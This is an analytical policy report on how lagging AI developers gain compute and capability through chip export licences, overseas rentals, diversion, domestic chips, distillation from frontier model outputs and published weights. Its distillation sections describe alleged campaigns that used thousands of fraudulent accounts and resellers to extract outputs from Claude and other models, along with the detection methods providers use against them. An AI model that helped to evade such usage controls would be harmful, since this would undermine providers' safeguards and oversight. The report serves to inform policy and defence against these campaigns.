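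Several conditions protect American buyers. The seller must certify that exports will not delay American orders or take up factory capacity needed for them, and shipments of each model to China can't exceed half of those to customers in the United States. An independent American laboratory must also check the chips before they leave, usually by testing a sample. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and the seller must list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and certain other countries.

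The House Foreign Affairs Committee released the licensing records in November. The Straits Times' *US signed off on sales of nearly 900,000 AI chips to China* (2026) reports that companies had asked to ship 3.4 million chips to China between December 2025 and May 2026, and that the Commerce Department had approved about 879,000, or about a quarter. Freedom Bunker's *Revealed* (2026) puts the exact figure at 879,868 chips by 11 May, in 21 applications. If Nvidia and AMD had shipped them all within the 50% limit, American customers would have had to receive at least 1.76 million chips of the same two models.

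Tencent got approval for 150,000 chips, Alibaba for 75,000, Baidu for 43,000 and the carmaker BYD for 4,000. The Pentagon lists all four as Chinese military companies, and together they account for 31% of the approved chips. Alibaba's Qwen models appear among the leading followers more often than models from the other three. The committee's chairman, Brian Mast, alleges that two other companies named in Nvidia's applications are fronts for smuggling.

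Few of the approved chips seem to have arrived at first, so the approvals are a poor measure of how much compute Chinese companies gained. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* (2026) reports that about ten companies had permission to buy H200s by May but had received none. In July, a Commerce Department official told the committee that shipments had begun but were very few. Nvidia now says it has stopped shipping H200s to China despite having some licences. The committee's records do not show how many chips reached their buyers, so the figure of 879,868 is best treated as an upper limit on licensed sales in those months.

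### Renting capacity abroad

For several years, Chinese companies could rent advanced AI chips abroad, which was simpler than buying them. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of these chips as the United States tightened its controls on China. Companies built data centres there and rented the capacity to Chinese customers. Chinese companies had less reason to smuggle the chips onward when they could use them where they were, apparently legally.

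That belief about the law was reasonable. The bureau had barred exports to third countries "for an entity" headquartered in China, but had not clearly extended the ban to renting. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that selling computing capacity fell outside export controls, because the provider does not send the customer any goods, software or technology.

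No published figure covers all the computing power that Chinese companies rent, but data-centre growth in Malaysia gives some idea of the scale. In ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, recorded in January 2025, the chip analyst Dylan Patel said Malaysia had been adding about three gigawatts of capacity over a few years, roughly as much as Meta had worldwide at the start of 2024. He thought much of it was for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, and other Chinese companies. ByteDance was also a leading customer of Oracle's and Google's cloud services.

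If each AI chip uses two kilowatts, including its share of the server and the cooling, three gigawatts could run 1.5 million chips. Chinese companies would have rented far fewer, since Microsoft and others use some of the space and many data centres hold ordinary servers. But even a tenth of that capacity would run 150,000 chips, as many as Tencent received approval to buy.

A follower can run the same calculations on rented chips as on chips it owns, but renting makes it depend on a provider that can end the contract or come under pressure from the US government.

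### The rule on remote access

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) announced in November that the government would treat such rentals as a way around the existing controls. The rule took effect on 19 November. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.

Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad if they know that it provides, or will provide, more than 12 million TPP to companies headquartered in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. At 15,800 TPP each, about 760 H100s would reach the threshold. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) cites TechCrunch's rounder figure of 750 H100s or H200s. With that many chips, the training run in the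 earlier example would take five and a half months.

The threshold is low by the standards of earlier rules. The Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, but the Trump administration never enforced it. The rule would have let many foreign buyers import up to 26.9 million TPP a year without a licence, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s. However, the older limit applied to what a buyer imported in a year, while the new one applies to what Chinese customers can use at a site.

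The bureau adds up capacity by data centre and counts sites that share work as one. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) advises operators with several sites to check whether the bureau would count them together. On this reading, a follower might still rent 700 chips at each of ten unconnected data centres without triggering the requirement. It could use them to serve customers or run separate experiments, but connecting them to train one large model would probably put them over the limit.

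The rule also applies to chips that are already abroad. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the operator of a data centre in Thailand that now serves Thai banks may need a licence if it later rents its chips to a Chinese developer. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the licence requirement also covers a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is training a model for a Chinese company. Exporters must find out who the data centre's customers are. If the data centre won't provide enough information, the bureau will presume that the exporter knew of the forbidden use.

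Operators that already provide "significant" computing to Chinese companies have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future chip supplies. They don't need a licence for systems that only recommend products, services or content, provided the exporter reports the arrangement. ByteDance might therefore keep renting chips from an unlicensed operator to choose videos for TikTok users, but not to train a chatbot.

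A separate requirement covers chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the buyer wants them for. The bureau considers the risk of diversion in these countries higher than normal. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if the supplier files monthly reports. Holland & Knight also lists the United Arab Emirates, where only certain approved parties are exempt.

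It is less clear whether the new requirement covers data centres inside the United States. An export control normally applies when goods leave the country or change hands abroad, so a chip that Oracle keeps in Texas and rents to ByteDance appears not to be covered. Senators sent the Commerce Department a letter a week before the rule took effect, asking it to deal with the American subsidiaries of Chinese companies, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026).

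The bureau's legal position is also open to challenge. It now maintains that the 2023 rule always covered chips exported for a data centre where a Chinese user had more than half of the computing capacity, and it has told companies that broke the rule to report themselves. The law firm WilmerHale doubts whether the bureau has the power to control computing services at all. The bureau had itself supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, which Congress has not passed.

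The rule may still change, since the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027. Trump said on 20 November that the government would not allow data centres to "go into other countries because China will take all of them", and promised heavy penalties, but gave no details. The Chinese government called the new controls economic coercion. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centres there will have to disclose their AI chip imports and power use.

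### Diversion and the Megaspeed case

Diversion occurs when chips sold to a permitted buyer end up with someone who could not have bought them legally. The buyer may be a shell company or a real business that resells part of an order. Officials see the original sale but often have no record of what happens afterwards, so this route is the hardest to measure.

The best-known case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that bought large numbers of Nvidia chips. *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026) cites reports of $12 billion in deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia and suspicions that some of the chips went to China. At an assumed $30,000 per chip, $12 billion would buy 400,000 chips, or fewer if the deals included servers and networking equipment. That estimate covers all the deals, and nobody has publicly established that any chips were diverted.

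The Commerce Department opened its investigation in 2024. It asked Nvidia for records in May 2025, and in June Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed. American agents and local police inspected a site in Singapore that month, and the Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation. Democrats in Congress want to know whether Nvidia contacted the investigators and whether anyone halted the inquiry. The Justice Department has not alleged wrongdoing by Nvidia or by Commerce officials, and the claims that Megaspeed diverted chips remain allegations.

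Rental and diversion are easy to confuse in a case like this. A company in Singapore could buy chips, keep them all where it said it would, and let Chinese customers use them over the internet. An inspector would find no chips missing. Before November, many lawyers would have considered this legal, whereas sending the same chips to Shenzhen without a licence would have been smuggling.

### Chips made in China

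Chinese production is the only one of these routes that does not depend on American chips. Huawei designs the Ascend series of AI chips, and SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures them.

Tom's Hardware reported in July 2025 that 200,000 Ascend 910B chips were expected to be made that year. The number is weak evidence because it is based on the assumptions that SMIC made 200,000 in 2024 and that its capacity did not grow. It also leaves out other Chinese designs and any capacity SMIC has added since. American companies planned to deploy more than 14 million AI processors in the same year, about 70 times as many. Even if Chinese output were five times the reported number, the American total would be about 14 times as large, and the American chips are also faster.

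Chinese chipmakers also depend on foreign suppliers for much of their manufacturing equipment. Quartz's *China gets around U.S. chip export rules, lawmakers warn* reports a House investigation's finding that Chinese companies bought $38 billion of advanced equipment in 2024, 66% more than in 2022. The sales were legal. The United States, Japan and the Netherlands had different rules, so a Japanese or Dutch company could supply a Chinese customer that American companies could not. The equipment can make many kinds of chip, and the share used to make AI processors can't be determined from the $38 billion total. But a factory can use a machine for years, so purchases in 2024 may add to Chinese output long after the three governments agree on common rules.

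A Chinese designer could also have its chips made at a foreign factory, but the November rule makes this harder. The bureau presumes that an advanced processor is a controlled data-centre chip, and the rule leaves manufacturers and packaging companies fewer ways to show otherwise when the bureau has not approved or authorised the designer.

### National shares of compute

In 2025 Epoch AI estimated that about 75% of the computing capacity in the AI supercomputers it could identify was in the United States and about 15% was in China. The estimate misses undisclosed machines, and Chinese companies have had good reason to disclose less since the controls began. It is also more than a year old, and American companies have been building data centres very quickly since then.

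More of China's capacity probably comes from American-designed chips than from Chinese ones, though the sales and production figures are too incomplete to give a reliable percentage. If Chinese companies had received a quarter of the chips that the Commerce Department approved by May, they would have gained about 220,000, more than the estimated output of Ascend 910Bs in all of 2025. Each chip would also have been faster than the H20, which was better than anything Huawei could then produce, so a count of chips understates the American contribution to China's compute.

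Epoch's figures also count computers by location rather than by user, so a cluster in Malaysia that ByteDance rents counts as Malaysian, and chips it rents from Oracle in the United States count as American. If rentals are as large as the growth in Malaysia suggests, Chinese developers have been using noticeably more of the world's compute than the 15% located in China. They could lose some of this rented compute from February, when operators abroad will need licences to keep serving them.

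## Learning from a frontier model's outputs

A lagging developer that can't get enough chips can still buy text generated by a better model running on someone else's chips. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI, which builds open models, calls this a shortcut to more compute in a February 2026 Interconnects post, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* A large cluster is a big financial commitment, while an API customer pays only for what it uses.

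In distillation, a "student" model trains on the outputs of a "teacher" model. Much distillation happens inside one company. In her *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary* (2026), Helen Toner, who leads a policy research centre at Georgetown University, gives the example of Google, which makes its fast, cheap Gemini Flash models by distilling larger Gemini models. The dispute is about companies training on a competitor's outputs, which the leading American developers forbid in their terms of service.

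### From prompts to a trained model

Suppose a follower wants to make its model better at fixing software. It first needs prompts, in this case bug reports with the code they refer to. Lambert writes in a later post, *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, that finding good prompts is now often the hardest part and a typical collection has about a million. The follower sends each prompt to the teacher and records the answer, along with any reasoning the teacher shows and any commands it runs.

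The follower then filters the outputs. It can run each project's own tests and throw away every fix that fails them. For a mathematics problem, it can compare the result with a known answer. Essays and legal advice have no such check, so a developer may use another model to remove duplicates and mistakes.

The follower then fine-tunes its own model on the outputs that remain. This works like pretraining but uses far less text. The Allen Institute's Olmo 3 used about 20 billion tokens at this stage, whereas pretraining takes trillions.

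A strong model can also grade a student model's work in reinforcement learning. The student might write eight solutions to each problem, and each needs a score. A simple program can check a sum. But CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a report from a Washington think tank, points out that it takes a very capable model to judge whether all of a large program's features still work after it is converted to another language. A follower without such a model can send the attempts to a frontier model and train on the scores. This takes many requests, since eight attempts at each of 100,000 problems need 800,000 gradings.

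### Training on probabilities and training on text

At each step, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. Google researchers introduced knowledge distillation in 2015, for image and speech recognition, as a way to make a student match all of a teacher's probabilities. If p(v) is the teacher's probability for token v and q(v) is the student's, training reduces this loss:

full-probability loss = Σₜ Σᵥ p(v) × log [p(v) / q(v)]

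The sums run over every position t in the text and every token v in the vocabulary. The loss, called the forward KL divergence, is zero when the two models assign identical probabilities.

An API customer normally sees only the token the teacher chose at each position, yₜ. The loss is then:

text loss = − Σₜ log q(yₜ)

Suppose that at some point in a sentence the teacher gives "so" a probability of 70%, "because" 20% and "but" 10%, while the student gives them 40%, 40% and 20%. The full-probability loss at that position is 0.18, and it reaches zero when the student's probabilities match the teacher's. If the teacher wrote "so", the text loss is 0.92, and it keeps falling until the student gives "so" 100%. The student needs to see many answers, including some where the teacher wrote "because", to learn how often to use each word. Averaged over enough answers, the two losses differ only by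 a constant, so text can teach the same thing but takes much more data.

Lambert regards most of today's distillation as a form of synthetic data, because APIs do not provide what a follower would need to match a teacher's probabilities. A follower can match them only if it can run the teacher itself, for example when the teacher's weights are published.

### What the student picks up

Worked reasoning transfers well, even from text alone. *The Distillation Game* (Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) tested a student model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The student solved 0.76% of them before fine-tuning, 3.43% after training on questions and final answers, and 52–55% after training on reasoning from GPT, Claude and Gemini. Some of that jump probably comes from learning a format, since a model that writes out its steps does better at arithmetic wherever it learned to do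 so. The experiment used the summaries of reasoning that these companies let customers see, so hiding the full version doesn't stop a student from learning.

Facts are harder to transfer, at least with some methods. In *On-Policy Distillation Teaches New Skills but Not New Knowledge*, Tang and Yang (2026) invented facts that no model could work out, so that they could separate facts from skill. Each fact was a table of random entries that turned two digits into a third. They taught four small models 20 of these tables and how to apply them in a chain, with each step using the previous result. They then made teachers from copies of these models, teaching some of them five more tables and others branching calculations, in which a model has to return to an earlier result after working out another.

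Each teacher then trained a fresh copy of the original model by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every next token. Google and Alibaba use this method in developing their own models. The usual loss is the reverse KL divergence, which swaps the two models:

reverse KL = Σₜ Σᵥ q(v) × log [q(v) / p(v)]

The students learned the skill but few of the facts. They scored 79% on average on branching calculations with a structure that neither model had trained on, compared with 0.7% for students whose teacher had no extra skill. They scored 13% on single questions about the five new tables and 0.5% on chains of such questions, though one of the four models scored 33% on single questions. Tang and Yang saw the same pattern outside the laboratory puzzle, where reverse KL raised competition mathematics scores by 6.5 percentage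 points but did not improve recall of recent facts.

The loss causes much of this. When Tang and Yang used forward KL instead, the facts transferred far better. Reverse KL weights each token by the student's own probability for it, so an answer the student rates very unlikely has little influence. If a question has two possible answers, and the teacher gives the right one a 99% probability while the student gives it 1%, the first training step pushes the student towards the right answer about 11 times as hard under forward KL as under reverse KL.

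Training on a frontier model's text resembles minimizing forward KL divergence, so a lagging developer that buys answers through an API should be able to teach its own model facts from them. But the model gets only the facts in those answers, while a reasoning method it learns from them can carry over to problems the developer never sent to the frontier model. Buying answers that demonstrate reasoning is therefore more useful than buying answers for their facts.

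The evidence on tool use is less direct. In February, Lambert thought that Claude Opus 4.6 was unusually good at long tasks with tools, and that training on its outputs was therefore worth trying. The followers that Anthropic accuses evidently thought so too, since tool use was among the main things most of them collected.

Gains can also be narrow. In *Imprinting* (2026), students improved on MMLU-Pro, the exam closest to the task they had trained on, but their scores on graduate science questions and on following instructions mostly stayed the same. *Knowledge Distillation Must Account for What It Loses* (2026) warns that a student can match its teacher's headline score and still lose other abilities that made the teacher reliable. Narrow gains, along with tuning to public tests, might help explain why DeepSeek's model did worse on CAISI's private tests.

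The strongest model is not always the best teacher. Lambert reports that the leading open projects have struggled greatly to switch to stronger teachers, and that a smaller, unexpected model often works best. Sometimes a teacher's outputs even make a student worse. A follower therefore needs absorptive capacity for distillation too, because it has to experiment to find out which outputs help.

### What Anthropic and the US government allege

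On 23 February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China. It alleges that the three companies got access through resellers, which spread the requests over many accounts. In June, Anthropic also accused Alibaba, over exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

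| Company | Exchanges with Claude | Tokens, at 10,000–25,000 per exchange | What the company was after |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | 1.5–3.8 billion | Reasoning, grading, replies on politically sensitive subjects |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | 34–85 billion | Tool use, coding, operating a computer, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | 130–325 billion | Coding, tool use |
| Alibaba | Over 28.8 million | 288–720 billion | Reasoning, software engineering, long tasks |

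Anthropic published only the number of exchanges. Lambert assumed a number of tokens per exchange and applied it to Moonshot and MiniMax. The Alibaba figures come from *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, an October report by the American think tank SCSP. The report gives a total of at least 44.8 million exchanges and about 49,000 accounts. SCSP cautions that all of these counts come from Anthropic and that no one has verified them independently.

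Anthropic says it identified the companies with high confidence from network addresses, details attached to the requests and, in some cases, confirmation from other firms. It traced some accounts to particular DeepSeek researchers, and the details of others matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. MiniMax was still collecting data when Anthropic noticed, and it moved nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of the model's release. If the attribution is right, that is good evidence that MiniMax wanted the newest model's outputs, but not of how much they improved MiniMax's own model.

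OpenAI has made similar accusations. It alleges that DeepSeek employees wrote code to collect outputs automatically and found ways around OpenAI's restrictions, according to Just Security. Google has reported a campaign of more than 100,000 prompts without naming who was behind it. In April, Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reported that White House science adviser Michael Kratsios had sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly Chinese groups of copying American models on a large scale.

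Lagging American developers have done this too. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* reports that, according to OpenAI, Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination that xAI had trained models on OpenAI's outputs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest official claim in September, in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of taking billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' strategy.

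### Problems with the advisory's dates

The agencies list 12 American models that DeepSeek allegedly distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. DeepSeek published the original V3 in December 2024 and the original R1 in January 2025. At least eight of the 12, including Claude 3.7, Grok 4 and GPT-5, came out after both, so they can't have helped train the original versions.

The agencies may mean later versions, since DeepSeek updated both models during 2025 and kept the names. That would explain how the list could include Claude 3.7, which came out in February 2025. But the advisory describes R1 as a model released in early 2025. Later versions also wouldn't explain the inclusion of Claude Opus 4.1 and GPT-5, released in August 2025, or Claude Sonnet 4.5, released at the end of September, because all three came out after the period in which DeepSeek allegedly distilled them.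 The list may combine evidence about several DeepSeek models from different times. It is poor evidence for what went into R1, though it doesn't refute the claim that DeepSeek distilled American models.

The agencies also claim that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it omits the cost of distilled data. That figure is from the technical report on the original V3, and of the models on the list, only those in the GPT-4 family could have been available in time to supply data for it. At the $40 per million output tokens that Anthropic charges for Fable 5.2, the 150,000 Claude exchanges that Anthropic attributes to DeepSeek would have cost at most about $150,000. The agencies may mean the cost of producing such data from scratch, which could be far higher, but they don't give a number.

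Kimi K3 is the subject of a similar disagreement. The advisory says that Moonshot extracted a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train it. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026, and K3 came out the following month. Lambert thinks this left too little time for Fable 5 to affect K3. Fine-tuning comes late in development, though, and MiniMax's quick switch suggests that a follower can start collecting outputs from a new model almost at once. A small contribution from Fable 5 seems possible, but K3 must have gained most of its ability before Fable 5 was available.

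### Whether distillation is the core of the strategy

Billions of tokens are a tiny fraction of a pretraining dataset but a large amount for fine-tuning. CNAS cites Epoch AI's estimate that R1's entire fine-tuning set was 6.4 billion tokens. At Lambert's rate, MiniMax's exchanges with Claude alone would total at least 20 times that. Distillation could therefore be the core of post-training, though not of pretraining, and this is more plausible at MiniMax than at DeepSeek. Interconnects describes DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as probably the work of a small team, with a negligible effect on its next model. Even if DeepSeek had used all of them for grading, with eight attempts per problem, they would have covered fewer than 19,000 problems.

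Lambert's broader objection is that reinforcement learning now accounts for more of a model's final performance. This training requires the student model to generate its own attempts, on its developer's chips, and another model's text can't replace those attempts. He also doesn't think Chinese companies can afford to use a model as expensive as Fable as a grader throughout the training. He expects distillation to remain useful for getting a model started in an unfamiliar area, such as a physics benchmark on which American models are far ahead.

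A researcher at the AI company Zyphra, which also distils from other models, goes further in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) and argues that distilled answers mostly help a model to solve its first few problems, so that reinforcement learning has some successes to reward. DeepSeek showed in its R1 paper that even this help is not essential. It took a model that had only been pretrained and taught it to reason by reinforcement learning alone, though this was less efficient and the results were somewhat odd. This shows that DeepSeek could manage without a purchased set of worked solutions. It doesn't prove complete independence from other models, because a model's pretraining text may contain their answers that people have posted online.

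CNAS argues that technically skilled companies in a fiercely competitive market would not go to this much trouble unless it was worthwhile. MiniMax's exchanges might have cost as much as $13 million at Fable 5.2's output price, so MiniMax presumably valued them (it may have paid much less by using older models and shared subscriptions). But a company may pay for useful data without depending on it. CNAS also points out that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed, which may leave its developers more reliant on American models. The Zyphra researcher replies that China has plenty of experts, and that companies distil because paying people to write solutions is slow and expensive. Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* likewise expects a complete cutoff to be a temporary setback, though a worse one for independent laboratories than for large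 technology companies, which have their own data.

CNAS accepts that no one can yet measure the effect of distillation. A direct test would train the same Chinese model with and without the distilled data, but outsiders have neither the model nor the data, and at full scale the test would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Benchmark scores can't isolate the effect either, and SCSP warns that convergence does not establish causation. Its approximate figures show the gap between the best American and Chinese models on Epoch's index shrinking from about 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then growing to 9 by November 2025, a year in which, according to the agencies, more Chinese companies took up distillation. American developers were also improving quickly that year, so the wider gap isn't strong evidence that distillation did little.

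Toner told the Senate that distillation clearly helps Chinese developers but is unlikely to be the main reason they keep up. In written testimony to the House committee on China, Kyle Chan said that distillation can improve models only to a limited extent. He added that Chinese laboratories have made real innovations and that American researchers recognise these in the laboratories' published papers. The White House memo claimed that distilled models match the originals only on selected benchmarks. Lebovic (2026) replied in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that this was no longer always true, citing the cybersecurity skills of Z.ai's GLM 5.1.

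The accused companies have said little, and The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* reports that none of the six answered requests for comment. A Chinese embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's development in AI. PC Gamer reports that the embassy had earlier dismissed the White House memo as "pure slander". A research centre at Fudan University in Shanghai sees the accusations as a way for the US government to unite Congress, officials and companies behind a common agenda. None of these replies addresses the details of the traffic. But CNAS quotes another Fudan researcher, Wang Xiang, as saying that Chinese companies "must break free from their reliance on shortcuts".

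Anthropic also warns that illicitly distilled models are unlikely to keep the teacher's safeguards. *Imprinting* complicates this, because students in its experiments picked up some of a teacher's tendency to avoid or accept harm along with the skill they were learning, though the effect was weaker with some teachers. Such a tendency also protects much less than the monitoring and account checks around a commercial model, which a student cannot inherit.

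### Countermeasures and their cost to customers

Developers' simplest defence is to show less of a model's reasoning. OpenAI hides its models' full reasoning by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's, probably for fear of distillation. As a result, honest users can no longer check how a model reached its answer, and outside researchers can no longer study Gemini's full reasoning, on which they had based some prominent early work.

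Developers also look for suspicious patterns of use. Anthropic has built classifiers that search for very large numbers of similar prompts aimed at one skill, and for accounts that act together. It shares its findings with other laboratories and cloud companies. It has also tightened identity checks in its programmes for students, security researchers and start-ups, because distillers had exploited these most often. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies tell providers to watch for use that continues day and night without the breaks a person would take, and for new subscriptions that reach their limits immediately.

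Many honest customers fit these descriptions. For example, a company may run an automated service all night. *Adversarial Distillation*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, acknowledges that every technique it lists also has harmless uses. Suppose a provider has 10 million accounts, of which 25,000 belong to distillers, and its detector catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. It would flag 22,500 distillers and almost 100,000 honest customers, so about four out of five flagged accounts would be innocent. Toner expects tighter controls to obstruct normal business in this way.

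Cloud companies make detection even harder. Customers can use Claude through Amazon, which promises not to share prompts or outputs with the model's developer. This protects businesses with confidential data, but Anthropic may never see part of a campaign as a result.

Most controversially, the agencies advise providers to make their answers less useful to suspected distillers without telling them. A provider might limit the depth of the reasoning, vary its style or switch the account to a weaker model. The Next Web objects that customers flagged by mistake would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. The detector in the example would wrongly flag almost 100,000 people.

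Researchers have tried to make a model's answers less useful for training other models while keeping them useful to readers. One method in *The Distillation Game* runs a small model alongside the original model, or teacher. It steers the teacher away from wording to which the teacher assigns a much higher probability than the small model does, because a student model trained on the answers would learn most from that wording. Allouah and colleagues put the overhead at about 1.6 times the teacher's normal running time, compared with 2.9 times for the leading alternative. They also found that earlier studies had overstated the strength of such defences by testing them only on students that gave every answer equal weight. Students that concentrated on the most useful answers had roughly 50% higher accuracy.

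A developer could stop selling API access to its best models and offer them only inside its own products. Lambert thinks this would be the natural response if distillation were really so dangerous, but he doubts that any leading lab will risk giving up such a basic part of its business.

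## Building on published weights

A frontier developer can close the account of a customer it suspects of distillation. A developer that publishes its weights gives up that option, because anyone with a copy can run the model on their own chips for as long as they like.

### What a follower gets from a download

A lagging developer that downloads published weights gets a finished system, provided it has the hardware to run it. Eight of Nvidia's GB300 chips are enough to run Kimi K3, but its developer, Moonshot, recommends at least 64 accelerators (Commey, *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, 2026). The larger of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models runs on a single 80-gigabyte GPU.

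The follower can also continue training the model. The weights already contain what the model learned in pretraining, so a company that wants a coding model can concentrate on code. Or it can use the model as a teacher to train another model. It then has access to the teacher's full output probabilities, pays no per-token fee, and can make as many requests as its own chips and the licence allow.

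A published model also gives other developers a working example of an architecture. Thinking Machines largely followed DeepSeek-V3 in designing part of its model, Inkling. Both are mixture-of-experts models, which divide much of the network into small "experts" and use only a few of them for each token. Each mixture-of-experts layer in Inkling has 256 experts, from which it picks six per token, plus two that are always active. But Thinking Machines also tested alternatives, and chose a less common way of encoding the positions of words because it worked better.

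### Pretraining and adaptation costs

The best-documented case is Composer 2, a coding model that the American software company Cursor released in March 2026. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), the company chose Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 as the base model after internal tests. Cursor trained it further on a large body of text, mostly code, and then used reinforcement learning on realistic programming tasks.

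Cursor's Lee Robinson said that about a quarter of the compute behind Composer 2 came from the Kimi base and the rest from Cursor's own training, VentureBeat reports. A common rule of thumb gives a rough idea of the amounts. Training takes about six operations per token for each parameter (weight) in use. Kimi K2.5 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses only 32 billion per token, and *Kimi K2.5* (2026), Moonshot's technical report, describes training on about 15 trillion tokens:

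6 × 32 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations

Moonshot had started from an earlier model, Kimi K2, so the base's total training compute was higher. If Robinson's one-quarter figure includes all of that compute, Cursor's own training took at least 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations.

On these figures, pretraining an equally good base with the same compute as Moonshot would have raised Cursor's training compute by only a third. But Cursor would also have needed many costly experiments to learn how to build it. As eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) describes it, Robinson's figure covers only the final model, so the download probably saved much more than a quarter of the total. Robinson also had a reason to stress Cursor's contribution, because the company had left Kimi out of its launch announcement and confirmed the connection only after users noticed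 it.

The extra training seems to have helped. Composer 2 scored 61.7% on Terminal-Bench, a test of command-line tasks, while Thinking Machines lists Kimi K2.5 at 51.3%. The two companies may have used different versions of the test and different software, so the 10-point difference is only a rough estimate of the improvement.

Cursor also used published weights for small-scale experiments. It gave copies of a smaller Qwen model three different amounts of extra training on code, then put them all through the same reinforcement learning. The copies that had become better at predicting code also earned higher rewards, which supported the plan for the full-size model.

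Teaching a model a new habit takes far less compute. Thinking Machines had Inkling train itself never to use the letter "e", which took about 27 minutes. Pretraining Inkling, which uses 41 billion parameters per token, on 45 trillion tokens took about 1.1 × 10²⁵ operations by the same rule of thumb. Adaptation can therefore take almost no compute or several times as much as pretraining the base model, depending on how much the follower wants to change.

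Downloading the best open model brings a follower to that model's level, which is still months behind the closed frontier. To go further, the follower has to do its own training or wait for the next release. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* says that the company reused the same Kimi base for Composer 2.5, but is now training a much larger model from scratch with SpaceXAI, using ten times as much total compute.

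### From Llama to Qwen and Kimi

In the early years of open models, Chinese developers learned from Meta's Llama. The Beijing start-up 01.AI used Llama's architecture for its first Yi models in 2023 but trained the weights itself. In 2025, American developers were often learning from Chinese open models.

Inkling is a clear recent example. Thinking Machines pretrained it from scratch, then began post-training by fine-tuning it on examples written by open models, including Kimi K2.5. This fine-tuning used a small fraction of the post-training compute. Most of the rest went to reinforcement learning, with more than 30 million attempts at tasks. Inkling scored about the same as Kimi K2.5 on graduate science questions and 12 points higher on Terminal-Bench, so it did more than imitate that model. The examples probably served mainly to get reinforcement learning started, which is what the Zyphra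 researcher expects distilled answers to do.

Abilities may also pass through a published model without the original developer's knowledge. If Moonshot, a Beijing company, trained Kimi K2.5 on any of the Claude answers it allegedly collected, some of Claude's abilities may have reached the American company Thinking Machines through that model.

Most open models are available on the website Hugging Face, which counts downloads and derivatives (models made by adapting a published one). *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models there. Chinese models overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025. By March 2026 they had 1.15 billion downloads, compared with 723 million for American models and 163 million for European ones. The share of new derivatives based on Meta's models fell from 44% in August 2024 to 11% in February 2026, while the share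 based on Alibaba's Qwen reached 69%.

Hugging Face published newer counts in August. CCPIT's *Alibaba's Qwen becomes world's most downloaded open AI model* (2026) gives the downloads, and Constellation Research quotes the report on derivatives:

| Developer | Country | Downloads in 2026 | Derivatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | China | 2.045 billion | 151,448 |
| Google | United States | 418 million | 82,506 |
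| Meta | United States | 227 million | about 58,000 |

Alibaba claims more than 300,000 derivatives, Fortune (2026) reports, about twice Hugging Face's figure.

Download counts exaggerate Qwen's lead as a base for other developers. Automated systems download small models repeatedly, while a company that downloads a large model once may serve thousands of customers with it. About three-quarters of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted were of models with fewer than 10 billion parameters. When they compared large models with others of similar size and age, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super did 17 to 20 times better than their benchmark, while DeepSeek V3.2 fell well short of it. The number of derivative models is better evidence of what people build on. Qwen leads Google by less than two to one in derivatives, compared with almost five to one in downloads.

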